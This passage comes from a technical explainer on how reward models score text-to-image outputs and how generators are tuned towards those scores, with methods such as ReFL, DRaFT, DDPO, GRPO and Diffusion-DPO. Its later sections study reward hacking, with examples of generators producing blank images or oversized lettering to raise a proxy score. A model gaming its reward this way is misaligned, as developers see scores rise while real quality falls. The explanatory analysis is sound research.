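| Rich human feedback | They flagged inappropriate images | None, because flagged images were removed |
| VisionPrefer | Yes, GPT-4 Vision gave a rating | One quarter of the average |

Xu, Liu and colleagues gave ImageReward's raters checkboxes for sexual content, violence, content that defames a group, and images that caused psychological discomfort. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. Raters did not score harmlessness on a scale, and the reward model learned only from their rankings, so ticking the "violent" box had no effect unless the rater also ranked the image lower. Raters could also skip tasks involving gore or pornography, so some of the clearest cases may never have reached the training data.

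Researchers filtered prompts and images in several ways. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing certain phrases and banned users who made "not safe for work" images. Wu, Hao and colleagues removed prompts that a classifier or DALL-E 2's safety checker rejected. Liang and colleagues discarded about 300 of 16,000 training images because raters flagged the images or their prompts as inappropriate. Annotators for *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a dataset for testing how well images match their prompts, also identified inappropriate images and decided whether to discard them.

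Filtering out unsafe images makes sense for protecting raters or publishing a clean dataset. But if the data has no comparisons in which an unsafe image loses to a safe one, the labels can't teach a reward model to score unsafe images lower. Filters also miss some unsafe images. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some explicit images remain in Pick-a-Pic, and users' choices between those images count as much as any others.

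VisionPrefer includes harmlessness directly in an image's score, but the score is an average, so high ratings on the other criteria can outweigh a low one for harmlessness. An image rated 5 for following the prompt, aesthetics and fidelity but 1 for harmlessness averages 4. An image rated 3 on the first three criteria and 5 for harmlessness averages 3.5, so the harmful image ranks higher.

### From choices to a number

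To turn choices into scores, most preference rewards use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every image a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of people preferring image A to image B, for the same prompt $c$, depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two images have equal scores, people prefer each one half the time. A gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring image about 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, and a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

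The reward model starts with poor scores and improves them one comparison at a time. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the image people actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid c)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen image 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Training pushes the chosen image's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is stronger the lower the predicted probability of the choice. It is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

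PickScore and HPSv2, the reward model trained on HPDv2, use an equivalent formula. PickScore also learns from ties by treating each image as having a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, which pulls the two scores together. HPSv3, the reward model Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3, predicts a range of plausible scores for each image instead of a single number. When the ranges are wide, the predicted probability that people prefer one image to the other moves towards 50 per cent.

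### What a comparison cannot teach

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so zero has no special meaning and no particular score marks an image as acceptable. The network will score both a good picture of a dog and a good picture of a bridge, but no rater compared the two, so the comparisons don't directly show which should score higher.

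A fault that both images share cancels out in the same way. If two pictures of a pianist each show six fingers on the left hand and the rater picks the one with nicer lighting, the reward model learns something about lighting. Nothing in the data shows that both hands were wrong. Likewise, if a harmless prompt produces two sexualised pictures, the rater has to prefer one of them or call it a tie.

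The model can still learn about six-fingered hands from other pairs, in which only one hand is wrong. It therefore helps to compare images from several generators, since images from one generator tend to share its weaknesses. Photographs also help, because real hands nearly always have the right number of fingers. HPDv2 includes about 28,000 photographs, and HPDv3 adds nearly 58,000 more attractive ones. To teach a model about safety in the same way, researchers would need to pair unsafe images with safe ones for the same prompt, but the filters remove many of the images they would need.

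A reward model may not learn about a fault even when raters notice it in both images. Xu, Liu and colleagues told raters to mark two images as tied if they matched the prompt equally well and were harmful in different ways, unless one was clearly more likely to hurt users. But their training method drops ties, so a rater could judge both images harmful without affecting the reward model.

Labels on individual images avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their reward $r$ to predict the label $y$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, by minimising the squared error $(y - r)^2$. If both images in a pair are bad, both should score close to 0. Wu, Huang and Wei also had separate ratings for every image, but they used them only to rank the images for each prompt. The ranking is therefore the same whether all the images for a prompt get the lowest rating for harmlessness or all get the highest.

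Individual scores have a weakness too, since one person's 4 may be another person's 3. In Liang and colleagues' data, all three raters gave the same score only about a quarter of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other about 85 per cent of the time.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

Researchers usually test a reward model on image pairs left out of its training data, counting how often it gives the higher score to the image people chose. ImageReward did so 65.1 per cent of the time on its own test set, close to the 65.3 per cent rate at which its raters agreed with each other. HPSv2 reached 83.3 per cent on the HPDv2 test set, where two raters agreed 78.1 per cent of the time. A model can pick the chosen image more often than a single rater does because it is trained on many people's choices and can predict the typical one.

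The second test set is easier because it includes generators of very different quality. Raters agreed on 93 per cent of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but on only 65 per cent of pairs comparing 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. When developers train a generator on a reward, the images being compared usually all come from that generator, so the harder comparisons are probably the better guide to how reliable the reward will be.

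Kirstain and colleagues described PickScore as superhuman because it predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted. The test had only 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap could be due to chance.

### Kinds of scorer

The preference rewards of 2023 mostly adapt CLIP or a similar model, BLIP. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which has one encoder that turns the prompt into a list of numbers and another that does the same for the image. The score measures how closely the two lists match, and training adjusts both encoders so that preferred images score higher. ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines the words and the image before scoring them. On the same data, BLIP was slightly more accurate than CLIP, at 65.1 per cent against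 63.0.

These models are small and quick, but they capture little detail. HPSv2 shrinks every image to 224 pixels square and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A flaw 35 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image is about the median size in Li, Gao and colleagues' test set of anatomical errors. It would shrink to about 8 pixels, roughly half the width of a patch.

Aesthetic predictors are simpler still. The best-known one is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images to predict a rating from 1 to 10. It doesn't use the prompt, so a picture of a horse gets the same score whether the user asked for a horse or a fish.

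This predictor nevertheless agreed with HPDv2's raters 76.8 per cent of the time, more often than ImageReward did. On Pick-a-Pic it scored 56.8 per cent, no better than random guessing under that test's rules, which gave partial credit for ties. HPDv2 told its raters to put looks first, and its test images varied widely in quality, which probably explains part of the difference.

Other rewards check specific facts. An object detector, like the one in the GenEval benchmark, can count the clocks in an image and compare the total with the prompt. Text-recognition software can read a shop sign and count how many letters would have to change to match the requested words. If the prompt asks for "OPEN" and the sign reads "OPFN", one letter in four is wrong, and a typical formula would give a score of 0.75. These checks don't depend on taste and can fail both images in a pair. But they ignore everything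 else in the image, so if the prompt asks for four clocks, four melted ones can get full marks if the detector still recognises them.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models had become the main source of rewards for image generators by early 2026. They handle complicated prompts better than CLIP and are generally more accurate. HPSv3, for example, passes the image and prompt through Qwen2-VL, a model from Alibaba, and adds a small network that outputs the score. Other reward models generate written reasoning before giving a score. Some newer ones check images against a written rubric, and one is trained on about five million votes from an online arena. The 2023 models are still used, mainly as benchmarks and as baselines that need little compute.

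Running a vision-language judge millions of times during training is slow and takes a lot of compute. These judges also need finished pixels, while most generators work on a compressed version of the image. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore built a scorer, DiNa-LRM, from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiNa-LRM adds noise to the compressed image, runs it through the generator's network, and computes a score from the network's internal features. The idea is that a network trained to generate images already represents much of what matters in a picture.

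DiNa-LRM makes less confident predictions on noisier images because noise hides detail. It replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a similar one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and sets the model's uncertainty to grow with the noise. At the researchers' settings, if one image scores 0.1 higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred is 76 per cent with no noise and 52 per cent at full noise. DiNa-LRM can also score the same image at several noise levels and combine the results.

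Liu, Yang and colleagues report that DiNa-LRM clearly outperforms earlier scorers built on diffusion models and comes close to the best of those built on vision-language models, with a fraction of the computation. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, so it learned from the same judgements of beauty, coherence and match to the prompt as HPSv3 did.

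## How a generator is trained towards a higher score

A reward model only gives an image a number. To improve the generator, developers have to turn that number into changes to its weights. Most methods for doing this pursue, exactly or roughly, the same objective: a high average reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They look for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$$

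The first term is the average reward, where $c$ is a prompt from the training set, $x$ is an image the generator makes for it, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability of making that image with weights $\theta$, and $r(x,c)$ is the image's reward. In the second term, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability for the base model, whose weights stay fixed. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

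The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned generator's own images. Suppose that for the prompt "a fox", the base model produces a photograph half the time and a cartoon half the time, while the tuned generator produces only cartoons. Each cartoon is now twice as likely as before, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty is about 0.03 points of reward. If the tuned generator instead produced only images that were a million times more likely than before, the divergence would be 13.8 and the penalty 0.55. The penalty therefore does more to prevent images the base model would rarely make than to preserve variety. It also does little to prevent unsafe images that the base model already makes often.

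Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) added this penalty in *DPOK* because a generator trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose abilities the base model had. They couldn't compute the divergence for finished images, because countless denoising paths can lead to the same image. Instead, they added up the divergences of the individual denoising steps, which gives an upper bound on the divergence for finished images.

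### Following the reward's gradient

Most preference rewards are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, extends that calculation back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The developer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score.

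Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, called this method DRaFT. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradients can become extremely large. To save memory, they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Even so, they got better results by backpropagating through only the last few steps, and using the last step alone gave the most reward per unit of computation. Another version added fresh noise to the finished image, denoised it again and used the extra gradients. With two noisy copies, it learned about twice as fast for roughly 10 per cent more computation.

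ReFL, a slightly earlier method, was published alongside the ImageReward model. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran the sampler without tracking gradients until a randomly chosen point between steps 30 and 40 of a 40-step run. They then used the network to estimate the clean image in one step, scored the estimate and backpropagated through that step alone. They chose late steps because ImageReward's scores were low for every estimate during the first 15 steps, and generally separated good images from bad ones only after the 30th. They also trained the generator on ordinary captioned images instead of using a KL penalty.

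Xu, Liu and colleagues found that using the last step alone made training very unstable, while Clark and colleagues found that it worked best. One possible reason for the difference is that DRaFT changes only the small added matrices, which limits how far an update can move the generator.

Both methods change the whole generator, since it uses the same weights at every step. But a gradient from a late step measures the effect of late adjustments, and the layout is settled by then. The gradient is therefore probably more useful for improving colour and texture than for correcting the number of oranges.

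These methods also need a reward that changes smoothly with the image. An object detector's count jumps from three clocks to four, so it has no useful gradient. A written verdict from a vision-language model and a vote from a person have no useful gradient either. Clark and colleagues argue that developers can compute or approximate gradients for many rewards, and that ignoring those gradients wastes information.

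### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning can use any reward that returns a number. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method that treats each denoising step as a decision. The decision is which slightly cleaner image comes next, given the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image gets its score.

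It relies on a sampler that adds some randomness at every step. The network predicts where the next image should be, and the sampler picks a point near that prediction. The probability of each pick follows a bell curve, so it is easy to calculate, even though the probability of the finished image isn't. DDPO estimates how to change the weights with a formula called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

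If a finished picture scores well, the update moves each of the network's predictions towards the point that the sampler randomly picked at that step, which makes the same sequence of points more likely next time.

Black and colleagues trained a generator on rewards that a prompt could not express, such as the size of the image file. When they rewarded small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest. When they rewarded large files, it added fine noise and sharp edges. They also had a vision-language model describe each image, and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. The base model had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have taught it nothing. It improved at that prompt because it was rewarded for images of other animals on bikes. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, which nobody had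 asked for.

DDPO has no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimisation. Fan and colleagues independently developed DPOK at about the same time, which uses the same kind of policy gradient but adds the penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion on ImageReward and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator on a fixed set of its own earlier images, weighted by reward. DPOK generally did better on prompt fidelity and image quality. It scores new images after every update, so it can move further from the base model than supervised fine-tuning, which can only favour images the base model already makes.

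### Comparing images within a group

A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, deals with this by making several images for the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, is called the advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

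Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean score of 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224.

| Image | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

Training makes the steps that led to C and D more likely and those that led to A and B less likely. It gives A and D three times as much weight as B and C.

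The advantage contains no information about why D scored highest. Suppose the prompt was "a woman on a beach", and D has warm evening light, a bare chest and a sixth finger. The update makes all three more likely. Over thousands of groups, features unrelated to the score appear about as often in losing images as in winning ones, so their effects roughly cancel. Features that raise the score appear more often in winning images, so training makes them more common. If the reward model tends to give bare skin a higher score, training will produce more of it. Extra fingers will also become more common if the reward model gives elaborate poses higher scores and misses the extra fingers that come with them.

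Because the advantage is relative, the best-scoring image in any group with unequal scores gets a positive advantage, even if all four images are gory. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.503 give the same advantages as the scores in the table, though such gaps may be just noise in the reward model. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, describe "illusory advantages" from unreliable rewards as a major cause of reward hacking. They instead have a judge compare the group's images in pairs. Dropping prompts whose images all score about the same, as Alibaba's team did, also helps.

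GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of images, so it has to limit how far they go. It maximises the average over images and steps of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the generator made the image. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, there is nothing to gain from making a good step more than 20 per cent likelier before the next batch. This limits the change per batch, but many batches can still take the generator a long way from the base model. Only the KL penalty discourages that.

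### Adding randomness to flow matching

The usual flow-matching sampler adds no randomness, so the network's choices have no probabilities to adjust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing some of the noise in the image at every step. From the flow-matching equations, the network's current estimate of the noise is $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$. Their sampler removes a little more of this estimated noise than usual and then adds fresh random noise $z$:

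$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\Big(v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;z$$

The two changes balance, so in theory the sampler produces the same range of images as before. The setting $\sigma_t$ controls how much noise the sampler replaces. If it replaces too little, the images in a group are so alike that learning is slow, and if it replaces too much, image quality falls until every image scores zero.

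The new sampler also simplifies the KL penalty. At each step, the tuned generator and the base model sample from bell curves of equal width but different centres, so the KL divergence between them is the squared difference between the two networks' predicted directions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the step.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 GPUs, making 24 images per prompt. They used 10 denoising steps in training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The ten-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but they were good enough for GRPO, which only compares images within a group. Accuracy on GenEval, the test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63 to 95 per cent. With a separate reward for spelling, accuracy on written text rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The GenEval model was trained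 to draw two to four objects, but its accuracy on five or six also rose, from 13 to 48 per cent.

In *DanceGRPO* (2025), Xue, Wu and colleagues from the Chinese company ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong adapted GRPO in much the same way and also applied it to video. They gave all images for a prompt the same starting noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in their video experiments. When they used several rewards, they computed a separate advantage for each and added them up, so that a reward with a wider range of scores couldn't dominate.

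They also left out the KL penalty, reporting that it made little difference, but Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it mattered. Without the penalty, their generator still reached 95 per cent on GenEval, but its score on a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the quality score was 4.01, though training took longer. When they trained on PickScore instead, image quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures.

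DanceGRPO also shows that training a generator on one reward can lower its score on another measure. Training FLUX on HPS-v2.1, an update of the HPSv2 preference reward, raised its score on that reward from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a CLIP reward for matching the prompt raised the GenEval score to 0.687 and made the images look less "oily". In this case, the second reward had some of the effect one would expect from a KL penalty.

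Both methods give every denoising step the same advantage, including steps that barely affected the result. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes several remedies. After each step, DenseGRPO predicts the clean image in a single step, scores that prediction, and credits the denoising step with the change in score. TreeGRPO splits a half-finished image into several continuations, so that differences between their scores come only from the steps after the split. Another method adds randomness at one step and keeps the rest fixed. These remedies don't make the score itself more accurate.

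### Learning directly from people's choices

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models, trains the generator on people's comparisons without a reward model. It uses the fact that the generator that maximises $J(\theta)$ implies a reward of its own:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when two images for the same prompt are compared, so this reward can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected one $x^l$, with $\sigma$ standing for the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, the loss is

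$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

Training increases the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, compared with the base model. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, adapts this to image generators. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly, so the method adds noise to both images and measures the generator's error in removing it. The loss falls if the tuned generator reduces the base model's error more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

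Diffusion-KTO needs only a like or a dislike for each image. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, maximise the average of

$$U\!\left(w\left[\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]\right)$$

where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The reference level $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an estimate of how far the tuned generator has already moved from the base model, measured on unrelated images. They tried several shapes for $U$ and got the best results from an S-shaped curve, which flattens at both ends. Once a liked image is well above the reference level, making it likelier still gains almost nothing.

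Labelling images as liked or disliked could in principle teach a generator that two images are both bad, which a comparison can't. But Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues derived their labels from comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. They counted an image as liked if a user had ever preferred it to another, and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked images and 690,538 disliked ones. An explicit image therefore counted as liked if a user had picked it over another explicit image. Diffusion-KTO's images beat Diffusion-DPO's for 61.8 per cent of prompts when judged by PickScore, but for only 51.6 per cent when judged by HPSv2.

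Neither method generates images during training, so training can't reinforce new kinds of image that happen to score well. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues say that this kind of training avoids reward hacking. It does remove the reward model as a target, but the generator can still learn from any regular difference between preferred and rejected images, including nudity.

### Weighting the training loss by reward

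DiffusionNFT uses new images and a reward, as GRPO does, but trains the generator with almost the same loss as in pre-training. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, first convert each score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, based on how far it is above or below the group's average. With suitable scaling, the four images in the table would get 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. They then add noise to each finished image and minimise

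$$r\,\big\|v^+ - v\big\|^2 + (1-r)\,\big\|v^- - v\big\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the correct direction from the image to the noise. In the simplest version, $v^+$ is the generator's own prediction $v_\theta$, and $v^-$ is its mirror image, $2v_{\mathrm{old}} - v_\theta$, where $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of an earlier copy of the generator. For one noisy image taken alone, the loss is smallest when

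$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

The best image has an $r$ of 1, and the generator learns to reproduce it. An average image has an $r$ of 0.5 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The worst image has an $r$ of 0 and moves the prediction as far as the best image does, but in the opposite direction. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that pushes away from bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

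This method doesn't need the probability of each step, so it works with any sampler and doesn't have to store the intermediate images. In head-to-head tests, Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because they turned off classifier-free guidance, which the tuned generator didn't use either. The loss above has no KL penalty against the base model. The earlier copy limits how far the generator can change, but that copy is also updated during training. When Zheng and colleagues updated it immediately after every round, training was fast at first and then collapsed.

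### Leaving the weights alone

Best-of-n selection, which shows the user the highest-scoring of $n$ images, has diminishing returns. If scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 8 images is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Eight times the computation therefore raises the best score by less than one standard deviation. Xu, Liu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best of 64 images, but developed ReFL because generating so many images for every request takes a lot of computation.

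Best-of-n can only select from images that the base model generates. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.2 for 8 images and 3.2 for 64. A larger $n$ also makes the samples more likely to include an image that the reward model overrates.

In noise optimisation, a developer backpropagates the reward to the starting noise and adjusts the noise instead of the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues describe an early method, DOODL, as much slower to use than a tuned generator because the search starts again with every prompt. ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs less computation because it uses generators that make an image in one step. It also penalises starting noise that no longer looks random. For example, a vector of 16,384 random noise values nearly always has a magnitude close to 128, so one with a much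 larger or smaller magnitude would be unlike the noise used in the generator's training. But noise that looks random can still produce an image that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Needs the reward's gradient? | Main cost | Pressure on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT | Yes | Memory for backpropagation | Very strong |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | No | Many new images for each update | Strong, and grows with training |
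| Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO | No, and no reward model | Collecting people's choices | Mild, limited by a fixed set of images |
| DiffusionNFT | No | New images, but fewer updates than Flow-GRPO | Strong, and grows with training |
| Best-of-n | No | $n$ images for every request | Mild, limited by $n$ |
| ReNO, DOODL | Yes | A new search for every request | Strong, but only on one image at a time |

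Training is much faster when it uses the reward model's gradients. Clark and colleagues raised a generator's aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses these gradients, than with DDPO, which doesn't. DRaFT's images improved at first but then became nearly identical, which also happened sooner than with DDPO. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, which started with a score of 0.239 on HPS-v2.1, using four methods. DPO raised the score to 0.241, DDPO to 0.297, ReFL to 0.357 and DanceGRPO to 0.365. These numbers measure how well each method raises the score it trains on, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean better images.

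By 2026, GRPO had become the standard starting point in research on tuning image generators with rewards. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers following Flow-GRPO since the middle of 2025. Wang, Zang and colleagues used GRPO to tune FLUX.2-klein-base, a newer open generator, and *OP-GRPO* (2026) makes GRPO more efficient by learning from images that earlier versions of the generator made. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still presents GRPO's loop of sampling a group, scoring it and computing advantages. DiffusionNFT is the main newer alternative, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators designed to work in very few steps. Researchers still often compare new methods with Diffusion-DPO and ReFL. Research papers mostly report work on open models, and commercial developers may make different choices.

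Researchers have also tried training generators without outside rewards. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, add noise to a generator's finished image and reward the generator for predicting that noise accurately. They expect its predictions to be more accurate when the image is realistic and matches the prompt. Used with GRPO, the reward improved object counts, positions and written text. But when they trained on every denoising step, the generator began to produce blank images, on which noise is very easy to predict. They avoided this by training only on the last 60 per cent of the steps.

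## When the score rises and the images get worse

In Kim and Cho's experiment, the generator's reward rose as it began to produce blank images, which nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation, and it can happen with any reward that only stands in for what people want.

### What counts as reward hacking

Let $r$ be the proxy that training maximises and $R$ the true reward, meaning how good an image really is. Nobody can compute $R$ directly. In the strict sense, a generator has hacked its reward if $r$ has gone up but its images are worse on average than the base model's:

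$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,c)\big] < \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(x,c)\big]$$

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add that $r$ must correlate with $R$ on the base model's outputs. Otherwise the definition would cover training on a reward equal to $-R$, which would make the images worse but was never a reasonable proxy. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the same threshold for image generators. Many papers use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any rise in the score that brings no real improvement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, a study of artefacts, defines it as exploiting weaknesses in the reward while doing poorly on the true goal.

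Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be unhackable, meaning that raising its average never lowers the average true reward. They showed that if a model may behave in any way, a proxy that genuinely differs from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Practically every useful proxy can therefore be hacked by some generator, and whether this happens depends on whether training finds that generator.

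Ordinary overfitting looks similar to reward hacking, but the same reward can detect it, because an overfitted generator scores worse on new prompts than on its training prompts. A generator that has hacked its reward scores well on new prompts too, so detecting the problem requires a different judge.

A reward can also measure what its designers asked for when they asked for the wrong thing. The contractors who ranked images for HPDv2 were told to put looks first. Suppose a generator trained on their rankings makes beautiful pictures that don't match the prompt. If the same contractors, following those instructions, would still rank these pictures highest, the instructions are at fault, but if they would rank them low, the generator has hacked the reward. In practice, the two problems often occur together.

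### How a rare defect takes over

The training objective $J(\theta)$ balances the average reward against a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. If the generator could learn any distribution of images, the best one would be

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its probability under the base model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The true reward $R$ doesn't appear in the formula.

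Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's images for a prompt show a fused hand, and the reward model scores these images 2 points higher than the rest, perhaps because fused hands tend to come with elaborate poses. The optimum multiplies the odds of a fused hand, initially 1 to 99, by $e^{2/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of images with the defect | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
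| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 36% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% | 1.92 |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, so the defect goes from about a third of the images to nearly all of them between the last two rows. A developer who looked only at the average score would think the last row was the best result. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the table shows only where training is heading.

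Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. GRPO similarly enlarges the scores when a group's scores are close together, because it divides them by their small standard deviation. He and colleagues found that leaving out this division slightly reduced reward hacking.

The formula also keeps some good images rare. If the base model hardly ever draws ten apples correctly, correct pictures must score much higher than incorrect ones before they become common.

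### Why high scores stop meaning good images

Part of the explanation is statistical noise. Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus an independent error. Choosing the highest-scoring images then partly means choosing those whose errors happened to raise their scores the most. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same variance, only half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this kind of noise makes the true gain smaller than it looks but can't turn it into a loss.

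They attribute the eventual loss mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and training then produces answers much longer than is useful. A preference reward for images could go wrong in the same way with colour. If raters chose the more vivid of two ordinary pictures, the reward model couldn't learn from their choices when vivid becomes garish.

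Rewards that check specific facts fail for a simpler reason. They don't measure anything else in the image. *GDRO* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way to tune generators, describes a generator rewarded for lettering that text-recognition software could read. The lettering grew until it dominated the picture, and other details disappeared. The software gave three tuned generators different accuracy scores, but most people who compared the generators' lettering called it a tie.

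A high score can also have no visible cause. Changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel the image. Researchers find these altered images, called "adversarial examples", by following the classifier's gradient. ReFL and DRaFT follow a reward model's gradient in much the same way, but they change the generator's weights instead of individual pixels.

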